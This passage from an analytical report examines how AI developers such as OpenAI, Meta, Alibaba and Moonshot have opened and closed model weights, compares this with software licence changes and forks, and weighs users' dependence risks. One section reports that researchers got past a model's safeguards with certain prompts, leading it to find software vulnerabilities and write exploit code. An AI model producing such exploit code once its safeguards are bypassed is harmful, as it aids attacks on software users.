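| Mistral | September to December 2023 | Open | None |
| Mistral | December 2023 to December 2025 | Mostly closed | Mixtral and others |
| Mistral | Since December 2025 | Open for Large 3 and Large 4 | Several smaller models |
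| DeepSeek | Since November 2023 | Open | Several smaller models |
| Moonshot | Since July 2025 | Open | A few smaller models |

### OpenAI

OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in June 2018. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text. At first it released only a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. OpenAI also described the decision as an experiment that would give researchers time to discuss how to publish such models, and admitted that others could reproduce its results.

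OpenAI released versions of GPT-2 with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August 2019. The full model followed on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Text from the full model was also only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version. In a survey by OpenAI's research partners, readers gave them average credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. Withholding the full model also offered less protection by then, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own model of the same size in August.

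In June 2020, OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, only through a paid online service. It said that the income would pay for research, that the model was too large for most people to run, and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. Only the last reason concerns safety. By then, OpenAI's flagship models had been open for two years, counting from the first GPT, or seven months, counting from the full GPT-2.

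Over the next five years, OpenAI published weights only for other kinds of model, such as its speech-recognition system Whisper. Then, on 5 August 2025, it released two open language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* (Jackson, 2025) compared their performance with that of o4-mini and o3-mini, two of OpenAI's smaller closed models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the company refined them with methods similar to those it used for o4-mini. They were therefore new models built for release rather than old ones OpenAI no longer needed. But neither was its flagship, and two days later it launched GPT-5, which is closed.

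In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had explained the plan by saying that customers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data. The chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune (2025) that he hoped to reach as many people as possible and enable new research. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* described the release as a response to competition, particularly from China. The timing supports this, because less than two weeks after DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

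These explanations fit together. A bank that refuses to send its data to OpenAI won't buy access to OpenAI's closed models, and without gpt-oss it might well have downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, so OpenAI gave up few sales by serving such customers.

In October 2025, OpenAI released a variant of gpt-oss for classifying harmful content, but it does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor. The main models OpenAI released in autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, are closed.

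### Meta closes its flagship

Meta gave LLaMA only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2, released that July, was the first version most businesses could use.

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for openness in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and that he did not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He expected outside developers to make Llama more efficient. He also expected Meta to lose little by giving it away, because competitors would soon catch up with any one model and selling access to models was not Meta's business. He thought open models were safer, too, since more people could examine them and large institutions would have more computing power than criminals using the same model.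 In April, however, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta made.

Meta retreated from openness gradually. In April 2025, it released two Llama 4 models and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it never released. That July, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as a sign that Meta might open-source less of its work.

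Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. It powered Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners could use it in their products (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta's flagships had been open for three years and six weeks, counting from LLaMA. But Llama 4 was a year old by then, so people waiting for a better open model from Meta had reason to suspect a change well before April.

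#### Why did Meta close it?

The earliest evidence suggests that Meta turned away from openness to make money. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported on 10 December 2025 that Zuckerberg was shifting the company's focus to a model that Meta would charge for and might keep closed.

Six months later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a safety reason. He told Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly biological risk (quoted in Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* partly supports his account, rating the model's chemical and biological capabilities as likely to be high-risk before the company added safeguards.

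Both reasons may be true. Meta was considering a closed model for commercial reasons four months before the launch, but its early training runs could already have raised the safety concerns. The commercial explanation also has a weakness, because Meta began selling general access to Muse Spark only in July 2026, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. Meta may have cared more about keeping the model exclusive to its own apps than about earning income from access.

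The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the open approach lost support inside Meta after Llama 4 disappointed. Wang, who joined in June 2025, apparently favoured closed models (Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'*). His preference can't fully explain the shift, because he was still in charge when Meta opened Muse Spark.

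Meta had also never presented the closure as permanent. Chang writes in *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* that, before the launch, Axios reported that Meta planned both open and closed versions of its new models, with some capabilities missing from the open ones. On the day it released Muse Spark, Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

### Meta opens a model it has replaced

On 10 August 2026, 124 days after launching Muse Spark, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Meta had trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, here Muse Spark. Meta also said it planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

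Zuckerberg published Meta's long essay *The Future is for Everyone* the same day. He argues mainly from the balance of power, saying that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business. He also wants America and its allies to lead in open models, which he thinks will require looser American rules on training data and on learning from other models' outputs.

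The lawyer example supports wide access to AI more than it supports open weights. Everyone could have the same lawyer through a cheap or free closed service, which is how most people will use Meta's models. Open weights matter to the argument only if people can't trust the company to keep offering the service on fair terms. That concern is reasonable, but it applies most to the flagship model, and Zuckerberg promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon," which may not include it.

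The essay omits the 2024 argument that selling access to models is not Meta's business. Meta had started selling access a month earlier. Zuckerberg also linked the return to open models to Meta's new AI division being "up and running," which suggests that rebuilding the company's AI work had caused the pause. Bloomberg and Wang gave other explanations.

In October, Meta released the weights of a large model only after launching a better one. On 12 October it introduced the Muse Wonder series, which *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models," through its paid API and its coding product. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

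Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Meta's open-weight model is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score by about one point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests. Some observers had thought it was a damaged version of the newer Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert is probably right, because Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to open version 1.2, and the title image on Meta's announcement has "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights" in its file name.

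Meta replaced its best model about once a month that summer. It released version 1.1 on 9 July (Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*), version 1.2 on 5 August (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*) and version 1.3 on 2 September (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026)). Version 1.2 was the flagship for 28 days. Meta kept its August promise to open the model, but published the weights 43 days after replacing it.

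#### Why did Meta return to open weights?

Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, to reassure investors, and to win political support as an American alternative to Chinese open models. Zuckerberg's essay supports the political explanation, since he uses it to ask Washington for several policy changes.

Meta also gave up little by releasing Muse Spark Open. Lambert places it well ahead of other American open models but behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download. Meta sold Muse Wonder, which Lambert ranks behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and considers similar to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Habibi's theory predicts both decisions, because only Muse Spark Open had free substitutes.

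European law is a less convincing explanation. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, says the release fits the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. But the exemption is for models that pose no systemic risk and have free and open-source licences. Muse Spark Open's commercial restrictions probably disqualify it.

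Wang described the October releases as part of a general policy. He said Meta usually keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open models.

### Alibaba

Alibaba released both open and closed models before September 2025, although commentators often describe it as an open developer that began to close that month. In January 2025, it released a strong closed model, Qwen2.5-Max. In late April, it published the weights of a new flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Just over four months later, on 5 September, it introduced Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, and kept the weights private.

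Alibaba's best models then stayed closed for about eleven months. According to Chang, in spring 2026 the company also withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, images, audio and video, and of Qwen3.6-Plus, a coding model. The next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, was closed too. Alibaba never stopped publishing smaller models, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that anyone could download the less capable Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

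Alibaba seems to have closed its best models to make more money from them. It also started charging for its Qwen Code tool and raised its cloud and storage prices by up to 34%. Analysts whom Chang cites blamed competition in online shopping, which was reducing Alibaba's profits. Openness had also achieved much of its purpose by then, since outsiders had made more than 113,000 versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* also mentions turnover in the Qwen team's leadership. That may have encouraged the spring closures, but it happened in early 2026, too late to explain the closure of Qwen3-Max.

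In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within days of starting to sell access to it. Its previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, was the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, so customers who wanted that level of quality from a Chinese developer had to pay for it. By August, they could download Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead. Moonshot had also shown how a licence could make large hosts pay, and Alibaba adopted a similar clause. These two changes arrived together, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more, and Alibaba may have planned the release before either.

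### Developers that stayed open, and some that did not

DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models since November 2023. The nearest exception was R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, which was available only on DeepSeek's website in November 2024. DeepSeek released the full R1 with its weights two months later. Its flagships have now been open for about as long as Meta's had been when Meta kept Muse Spark closed.

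Moonshot became more open over time, unlike most developers. Its early flagships were closed, although it published the weights of smaller models such as Moonlight in early 2025. The first flagship it opened was Kimi K2, in July 2025, six months after the open Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 became famous. It then released the weights of K3 and, by late November 2026, those of K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an interest in promoting such models, but the release itself is easy to check.

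Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 under a permissive licence. That December, it published a better model, Mixtral, and also began selling access to a stronger closed one. Since then it has switched between open and closed releases. Mistral Large was closed in February 2024. Anyone could download Large 2 that July, but any use beyond research required a paid licence. Medium 3, in May 2025, was closed, and Large 3, in December 2025, had fully permissive terms. Lambert noted that the weights for Large 4 were not yet available when Mistral announced it in October 2026. Mistral released them later that month, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026).

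Amazon was late to release a model with open weights. It began selling its closed Nova models in December 2024 and released Ergo with open weights on 1 December 2026 (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026). Customers can run Ergo on computers they rent from Amazon, so the company can gain from wide use of the model even though the weights are free.

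### How long after launch do the weights appear?

A developer that launches a model before publishing its weights is the model's only seller in the meantime. The table shows how long developers waited to publish the weights of models that people could already use, or at least read about. DeepSeek-R1 is included for comparison. Grok 2 comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Model | Launch or announcement | Full weights | Delay | Did the developer already have a better model? |
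|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days | No |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | About a year | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | None | No |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | August 2026 | Days | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 71 days | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Late October 2026 | Under three weeks | No |

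The Kimi K3 dates come from Lambert and from Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

An eleven-day delay gives Moonshot little time to sell exclusive access, though it can use the time to help hosts prepare. Customers could download K3 for most of its time as Moonshot's flagship. Meta's delay was longer, and no one could download version 1.2 while it was Meta's best model.

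In his essay's passage on competition between countries, Zuckerberg wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced models. If he is right, a company that waits 71 days keeps much of a model's commercial value and can still call itself a supporter of openness. He did not say that this was why Meta waited, and the extra safety training must have taken some of the time.

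OpenAI delayed GPT-2's release for nine months to look for misuse, and it wasn't selling the model. A long delay therefore doesn't prove a commercial motive, especially when the model has no paid version.

### Permanent closure, alternation or delayed release?

Only OpenAI's closure looks lasting. OpenAI has kept its flagships closed for six and a half years, through several changes in the competition and the release of gpt-oss. Google and Anthropic have never published their flagships' weights, although Google releases smaller models under the name Gemma.

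Alibaba and Mistral have each closed a flagship model and later opened another, with gaps ranging from a few months to about two years. Alibaba appeared open in August 2025 but closed a flagship within weeks, and although it appeared closed in May 2026, it had opened another by August.

Meta and xAI have opened large models after launching better ones. Meta has done this only once with a former flagship, so the main evidence for its policy is Wang's description. Meta's flagship has been closed for eight months, less time than Alibaba's flagship was closed before Qwen3.8-Max.

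No pattern is common enough to call normal, but developers that closed their flagship models rarely gave up open weights altogether. Alibaba and Mistral kept publishing smaller open models, and Meta released the open Muse Glimmer four months after the closed Muse Spark. OpenAI's long absence is the exception, and it began when few competitors offered anything close to GPT-3.

The intervals are also much shorter than the software companies' nine to fifteen years. The comparison is loose, because those companies still let people read and use the code of later versions, while Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights entirely. AI developers also make the choice far more often, because they have to decide whether to publish each new set of weights, and in the summer of 2026 Meta had a new set about once a month. A software company can keep the same licence for a decade without making a new decision.

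Competition helps explain why Meta and OpenAI opened models that trailed the best ones available, and why Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed when it led its Chinese rivals. It doesn't explain why Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the model appeared. Kimi K3 was the strongest open model at the time, so under Habibi's theory Moonshot had more reason than most to keep it closed. Moonshot's licence fees and shortage of computing power may explain the release.

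## What happens to those who depend on a technology that closes?

When a company closes a software project, its users can sometimes keep developing it without the company, as Amazon, Google and several start-ups did after Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis changed their licences. People who use an open-weight model can keep the version they have, whereas users of closed models can suddenly lose theirs. But few open-weight users could pay to train a successor as good as the developer's own, so most would have to switch to another developer's models.

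### Contributors before and after a licence change

Dawn Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, compared Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis with OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey, the forks that followed their licence changes. She counted commits (sets of changes to a project's code) and the lines of code added and deleted. She identified contributors' employers from GitHub profiles, email addresses, online searches and conversations with people in the projects.

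The table shows how many people contributed regularly to the original projects, meaning they made at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and at least five for the other two.

| Project | Period | Regular contributors from the company | Regular contributors from outside | Regular outsiders' share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Year before the change | 67 | 3 | 1% |
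| Elasticsearch | Year after | 65 | 2 | 1% |
| Terraform | Year before the change | 21 | 2 | 1% |
| Terraform | Year after | 24 | 2 | 1% |
| Redis | Year before the change | 6 | 12 | 54% |
| Redis | Six months after | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Redis lost more outside contributors than Elasticsearch or Terraform because it had more of them. Employees of Elastic and HashiCorp already wrote nearly all of Elasticsearch and Terraform. At Redis, regular outside contributors made almost twice as many commits as employees did, although employees added more lines, partly through a few very large changes. Many of the outsiders worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, which sold Redis as a service. The new licence threatened that business, and these companies' employees knew the code well enough to continue developing it elsewhere.

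The second Redis period is only half as long as the first, so people had less time to reach five commits. That can't explain a fall from twelve regular contributors to none. Foster found that some of the twelve made one to three commits soon after the change, probably to finish work they had started, and then stopped.

### How the forks developed

Of the three forks, Valkey had the most contributors who had worked on the original project. In its first six months, 29 people from 10 organisations worked on it, and 18 of them had contributed to Redis. OpenSearch had nine contributors who had worked on Elasticsearch in the year before the licence change, five of them Amazon employees. OpenTofu had 31 contributors from 11 organisations in its first year, but none had contributed to Terraform.

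Foster concludes that the forks drew on a wider range of organisations than the original projects, especially the two forks that began under the Linux Foundation. That seems right, but her head counts exaggerate the difference. For Redis and Terraform, she counted only people who made at least five commits each, but for Valkey and OpenTofu she counted every contributor from an organisation whose employees made at least five between them. She counted both of Samsung's Valkey contributors, for example, though they made only five commits in total.

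OpenTofu also depended heavily on one company. Spacelift, a start-up that sells Terraform-related services, made about 61% of the commits from the 11 organisations. By comparison, Amazon made about 34% of the equivalent commits to Valkey. More than 100 companies had signed the manifesto that led to OpenTofu, so most of the signatories did little or none of the programming.

OpenSearch became less dependent on Amazon by some measures but not others. Between its first year and the year to September 2024, the share of added lines written by Amazon's regular contributors fell from 80% to 63%, but their share of commits rose from 34% to 49%. The number of regular contributors from outside Amazon grew from two to six, though one person at the software company Aiven wrote about three-quarters of the lines they added. OpenSearch was still mainly Amazon's project when Amazon handed it to the Linux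 Foundation in September 2024.

All three forks were still releasing new versions in 2025. OpenSearch 3.0 came out in May and Valkey 9.0 in October. OpenTofu joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in April, two months after IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp. Development of Valkey continued after Redis returned to an open-source licence. Amazon and Google sell Valkey as a service, and the Linux distributions Fedora and Arch replaced Redis with it in their standard software collections.

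But these three are unusual. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to restrictive licences since 2018, and found only five lasting forks. MongoDB's users, for instance, got no major fork. The two lasting forks besides these three came from the same decisions by Elastic and HashiCorp.

### A fork after sixteen years

The illumos project is a much older example. Garrett D'Amore, an engineer at the storage company Nexenta, announced it in August 2010, days before Oracle's memo about closing OpenSolaris leaked. Sun had never published some parts of the system, so the illumos programmers first had to replace them. Several experienced Solaris engineers left Oracle around that time and joined companies that built on illumos.

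Since then, illumos has outlasted several of its backers. The consultancy OmniTI stopped developing its version in 2017, and volunteers took over. Samsung bought Joyent, a cloud company that had become a main contributor, and later passed Joyent's version to a smaller firm. In 2023, the start-up Oxide began shipping server racks that run on illumos.

The fork kept the technology available to companies that wanted it, but it did not restore Solaris's lost market position, and Linux is still far more popular. One part of Solaris, the ZFS file system, reached many more people because programmers also adapted it to Linux and other systems.

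### What made these forks viable?

All four forks had companies with a business reason to pay for them. Amazon needed a search engine and a database to sell, Spacelift needed a version of Terraform it could legally build on, and Nexenta's storage products used Solaris code. This seems to be the condition a fork needs most.

Experienced outsiders made the change much easier for Valkey, which launched within days. OpenTofu shows that newcomers can learn an unfamiliar codebase, although its backers already knew Terraform well from using it. A neutral home also helps, but OpenSearch managed without one for more than three years because Amazon could pay for most of the work. Neutrality probably matters more when competitors share the cost, as Amazon and Google do with Valkey.

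The forks also had to be affordable. Each began with a working product and its source code, so its backers paid only for maintenance and improvements. OpenTofu's first year would have cost about $6 million if all 31 contributors had worked on it full-time at $200,000 each, but the real figure was probably much lower because many made only a few commits. OpenTofu could also use the plug-ins that connect Terraform to cloud services, because HashiCorp had left them under an open-source licence.

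### Can the users of a model do the same?

People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using and fine-tuning them indefinitely, but they also need software to run the model, which may come from different companies. Several popular applications rely on llama.cpp, a free program for running models on people's own computers. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted. Individuals with no known company affiliation made about 65% of the changes in the project's early months but only about 30% by 2026, as the core team and corporate contributors took on more of the work. In February 2026, llama.cpp's founding team joined Hugging Face.

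Lee and colleagues see this as shifting control towards chip makers and Hugging Face. That dependence is real, but easier to escape than dependence on a developer's next model. llama.cpp is open source, and many chip makers and model developers have employees who know its code. If Hugging Face closed later versions, those companies could continue developing the last open one, as Amazon and Google did with Valkey.

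A model's weights don't give users the same option. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a network of steps, each of which turns inputs, such as data or an earlier model, into a new result. It calls a model "fully open and sovereign" only if all the inputs and steps that led to it are public. A company that has only the weights can add new steps, but it cannot redo the earlier ones.

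Suppose a company builds every new version of its product by fine-tuning the latest release from another developer. If the developer stops publishing, or publishes only on terms the company can't accept, the company may reach what Lin and colleagues call a "dead end". It can still improve the last model it received, but further progress on its own would take substantial effort, and it would fall behind competitors with access to better models.

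Lin and colleagues also show that training small models is one way to avoid depending on open releases. They trained a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, from scratch on public data. It performed competitively with rerankers built on other developers' open weights, and most of the experiments needed only a handful of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for AI. A university or a modest company could therefore replace an open-weight model that does one narrow job with one it trains itself. Lin and colleagues say it is unrealistic for them to compete with the leading laboratories at coding or general reasoning.

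They warn that a company could reach a dead end, but they don't describe one that has. The warning also applies to only one developer's models at a time, so a company can move its product to another good model as long as someone else publishes one. It would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, but it would keep its data, its tests and much of what it had learned.

### What did Llama's users do?

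No study seems to have followed Llama's users through Meta's move to closed models in April 2026, but download figures give some indication of what happened. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recorded 227 million downloads of Meta's models and 418 million of Google's in 2026, up to the middle of August. The Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT reports about 2.045 billion Hugging Face downloads of Qwen models, nine times as many as for Meta's.

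People were therefore still downloading Meta's models in large numbers, and many of those looking for an alternative had probably chosen Qwen. But the figures combine the months before and after the closure and include Meta models other than Llama. One automated system can also download the same model thousands of times.

Most of the move to Qwen seems to have happened before Meta's closure. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes Qwen as already dominating adoption measures at the start of 2026. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers in 2025, and better open models were available. Meta's closure may have harmed its users less than it would have two years earlier, because so many had a substitute or had already left.

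### How many people depend on Qwen?

Qwen now has the position Llama once had, so its users would be the most exposed if Alibaba stopped publishing open models. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research. That was 4.7 times Llama's total, which was therefore about 32,000. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Alibaba says Qwen has more than 300,000.

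People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026, even though Alibaba kept its flagship closed throughout. At that rate, a quarter or slightly more of all Qwen derivatives appeared in those months. Developers who fine-tune models seem to have cared more about the smaller Qwen models, which Alibaba kept publishing, and few of them could afford to train or run a flagship.

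These counts are a poor measure of how much anyone would lose. A derivative may be a student's experiment or a compressed copy that runs on a cheaper computer. The third-largest source on Hugging Face's list, an account called Unsloth, specialises in compressed copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Many finished derivatives also need nothing more from Alibaba. A company whose Qwen-based model sorts customer complaints well enough could use it for years. The counts also omit companies that build major products on an open model without publishing a derivative.

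### Cursor's dependence on Kimi

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built such a product. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. Cursor did not mention another company's model at the launch, but users noticed references to Kimi. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

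According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared possible base models on their coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, whether they could keep track of a program's state and how efficiently they ran. It picked Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, and trained it further, first on a large collection of mostly code and then on many realistic programming tasks, rewarding good solutions. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal test, up from 44.2 for its predecessor.

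Cursor had a good reason to want its own model. It was buying models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their programming tools (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). Using Kimi made it less dependent on those rivals but dependent in other ways.

| What Cursor depended on | What could go wrong | What Cursor could do |
|---|---|---|
| A file: the weights of Kimi K2.5 | Very little, once it had a copy and the right to use it | Keep running and improving Composer 2 |
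| A model family: future Kimi models | Moonshot could keep the next model closed or worsen its terms | Build on another family, or train its own model |
| A supplier: Fireworks, which hosted the model | Fireworks could raise prices or stop the service | Move to another host, or run the model itself |

Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026). Cursor could replace Fireworks more easily than it could replace Moonshot, because other companies can host the same weights but only Moonshot can make the next Kimi model. Cursor could still have switched to another model family. It had tested part of its training method on a small Qwen model, so at least some of its methods did not depend on Kimi.

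Cursor decided to train its own model from scratch. It wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute", and it announced a partnership with SpaceX that gave it access to xAI's Colossus computing cluster. The DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* suggested that Cursor might soon stop relying on Moonshot's models. By June, according to 凤凰网's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), Cursor had announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, pre-trained on over 100,000 GPUs, and SpaceX was buying the company for $60 billion.

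Renting 100,000 GPUs for a month at $2 an hour each would cost $144 million. That excludes data and staff, and is already more than twenty times the generous estimate for OpenTofu's first year. To stop depending on Kimi, Cursor therefore needed what a software fork needs, a backer with a reason to pay, but on a scale that very few companies could match. Cursor also seems to have acted because it wanted a more capable model, rather than because it feared that Moonshot would close.

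### Losing a closed model overnight

Users of closed models have no model file to keep if access ends. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government export-control order to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities immediately, so it disabled both models for every customer that day (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

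The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With certain prompts, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored general access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

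The shutdown probably did less damage than its length suggests, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too little time for many companies to rebuild their products around it. Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could return to the one they had used the week before. An order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would have done much more damage.

The model also came back slightly changed. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Customers of a closed service usually have to accept such changes. A company that runs a saved copy of an open model keeps the same model, but has to find and fix any problems itself.

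*Model Panic*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the next day, and its founder publicly criticised the sudden restriction. The release gave customers an obvious alternative, but R Street gives no figures on how many switched.

### Comparing the two kinds of exposure

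A customer of a closed model can lose access all at once but may regain it quickly. When the developer of an open model closes its next one, companies using the open model lose nothing at first, but their disadvantage grows as competitors adopt better models.

Suppose an outage costs a company $100,000 a day, so an eighteen-day outage costs $1.8 million. Now suppose the company instead uses an open model, and the developer stops releasing new versions openly. The ageing model costs the company $20,000 in lost business in the first month, $40,000 in the second, $60,000 in the third, and so on. Its total losses would pass $1.8 million in the thirteenth month. The slow loss can become just as expensive, but the company would have had a year to find another model. If switching cost $500,000, it would do best to switch early.

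A company's exposure depends on whether it can find a substitute in time. During the June shutdown, customers could turn to older Claude models, OpenAI's models or an open-weight model. Open-model users have several families to choose from in 2026, but they could lose many of them together. Most of the strongest come from China, and R Street Institute reports signs that Beijing may restrict overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such a restriction could stop several developers at once from publishing successors, though it could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

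Many companies face both kinds of exposure because they use open weights through a hosting service. If the host shuts down, they lose access that day, like the customers of a closed model. They can usually restore access by moving to another host with the same weights, which Fable 5's customers could not do. Moving is harder for a very large model under a restrictive licence, since fewer companies have both the hardware and the permission to host it.

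A company that relies on a closed model can keep an open one as a backup in case of an outage. It would need to test the backup with its product in advance and arrange enough computing power to run it. The backup might perform worse, but that could be acceptable for 18 days. Over several years, the company would have to replace the backup with newer open models, so even this protection depends partly on developers continuing to publish them.

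## How far does software history apply to model weights?

Open-source software has thrived for three decades, although many of the firms behind it later closed or restricted their projects. If open weights follow the same course, companies that lose access to one developer's new models can expect another developer to publish good ones. Software history explains fairly well why firms open and close a technology, but it is a poor guide to how long any one firm will stay open, because AI developers face a costly new decision with each generation of models and governments increasingly treat releases as a security matter.

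### Why open and closed software both stayed profitable

Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, makes the strongest case for the comparison in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. When open-source software spread in the 1990s, sellers of closed software feared that good free substitutes would wipe out their profits. Taboga gives four reasons why this did not happen.

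Open and closed software often served different customers. Organisations with their own engineers wanted code they could inspect and change, while most others wanted a finished system and someone to call when it failed. Closed-source companies also tied their software to services such as consulting and security, which a free program did not replace. The market also grew enormously. Free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, and the new online businesses bought databases and cloud computing.

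Many closed-source companies learned to make money from open source. Microsoft now supports Linux on its cloud platform. When Oracle bought Sun, it kept the MySQL database open source but ended OpenSolaris. A firm may therefore keep one technology open and close another.

A downloaded model similarly comes without the computing capacity, search tools and contractual guarantees that many businesses want. Taboga therefore expects open weights to move profits towards firms that control distribution, infrastructure or customer relationships. His prediction extends the complement argument from one firm to the whole industry. He adds that companies, not volunteers, make the leading open models, and that software firms whose main product became free did lose money.

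His history is thin, with no sales or profit figures and only a Wikipedia article as a source. It also explains how an industry survives, not how long one firm keeps publishing. It gives some reason to expect that someone will keep releasing good models, most likely companies that sell computing or chips, such as Alibaba, Amazon and Nvidia.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

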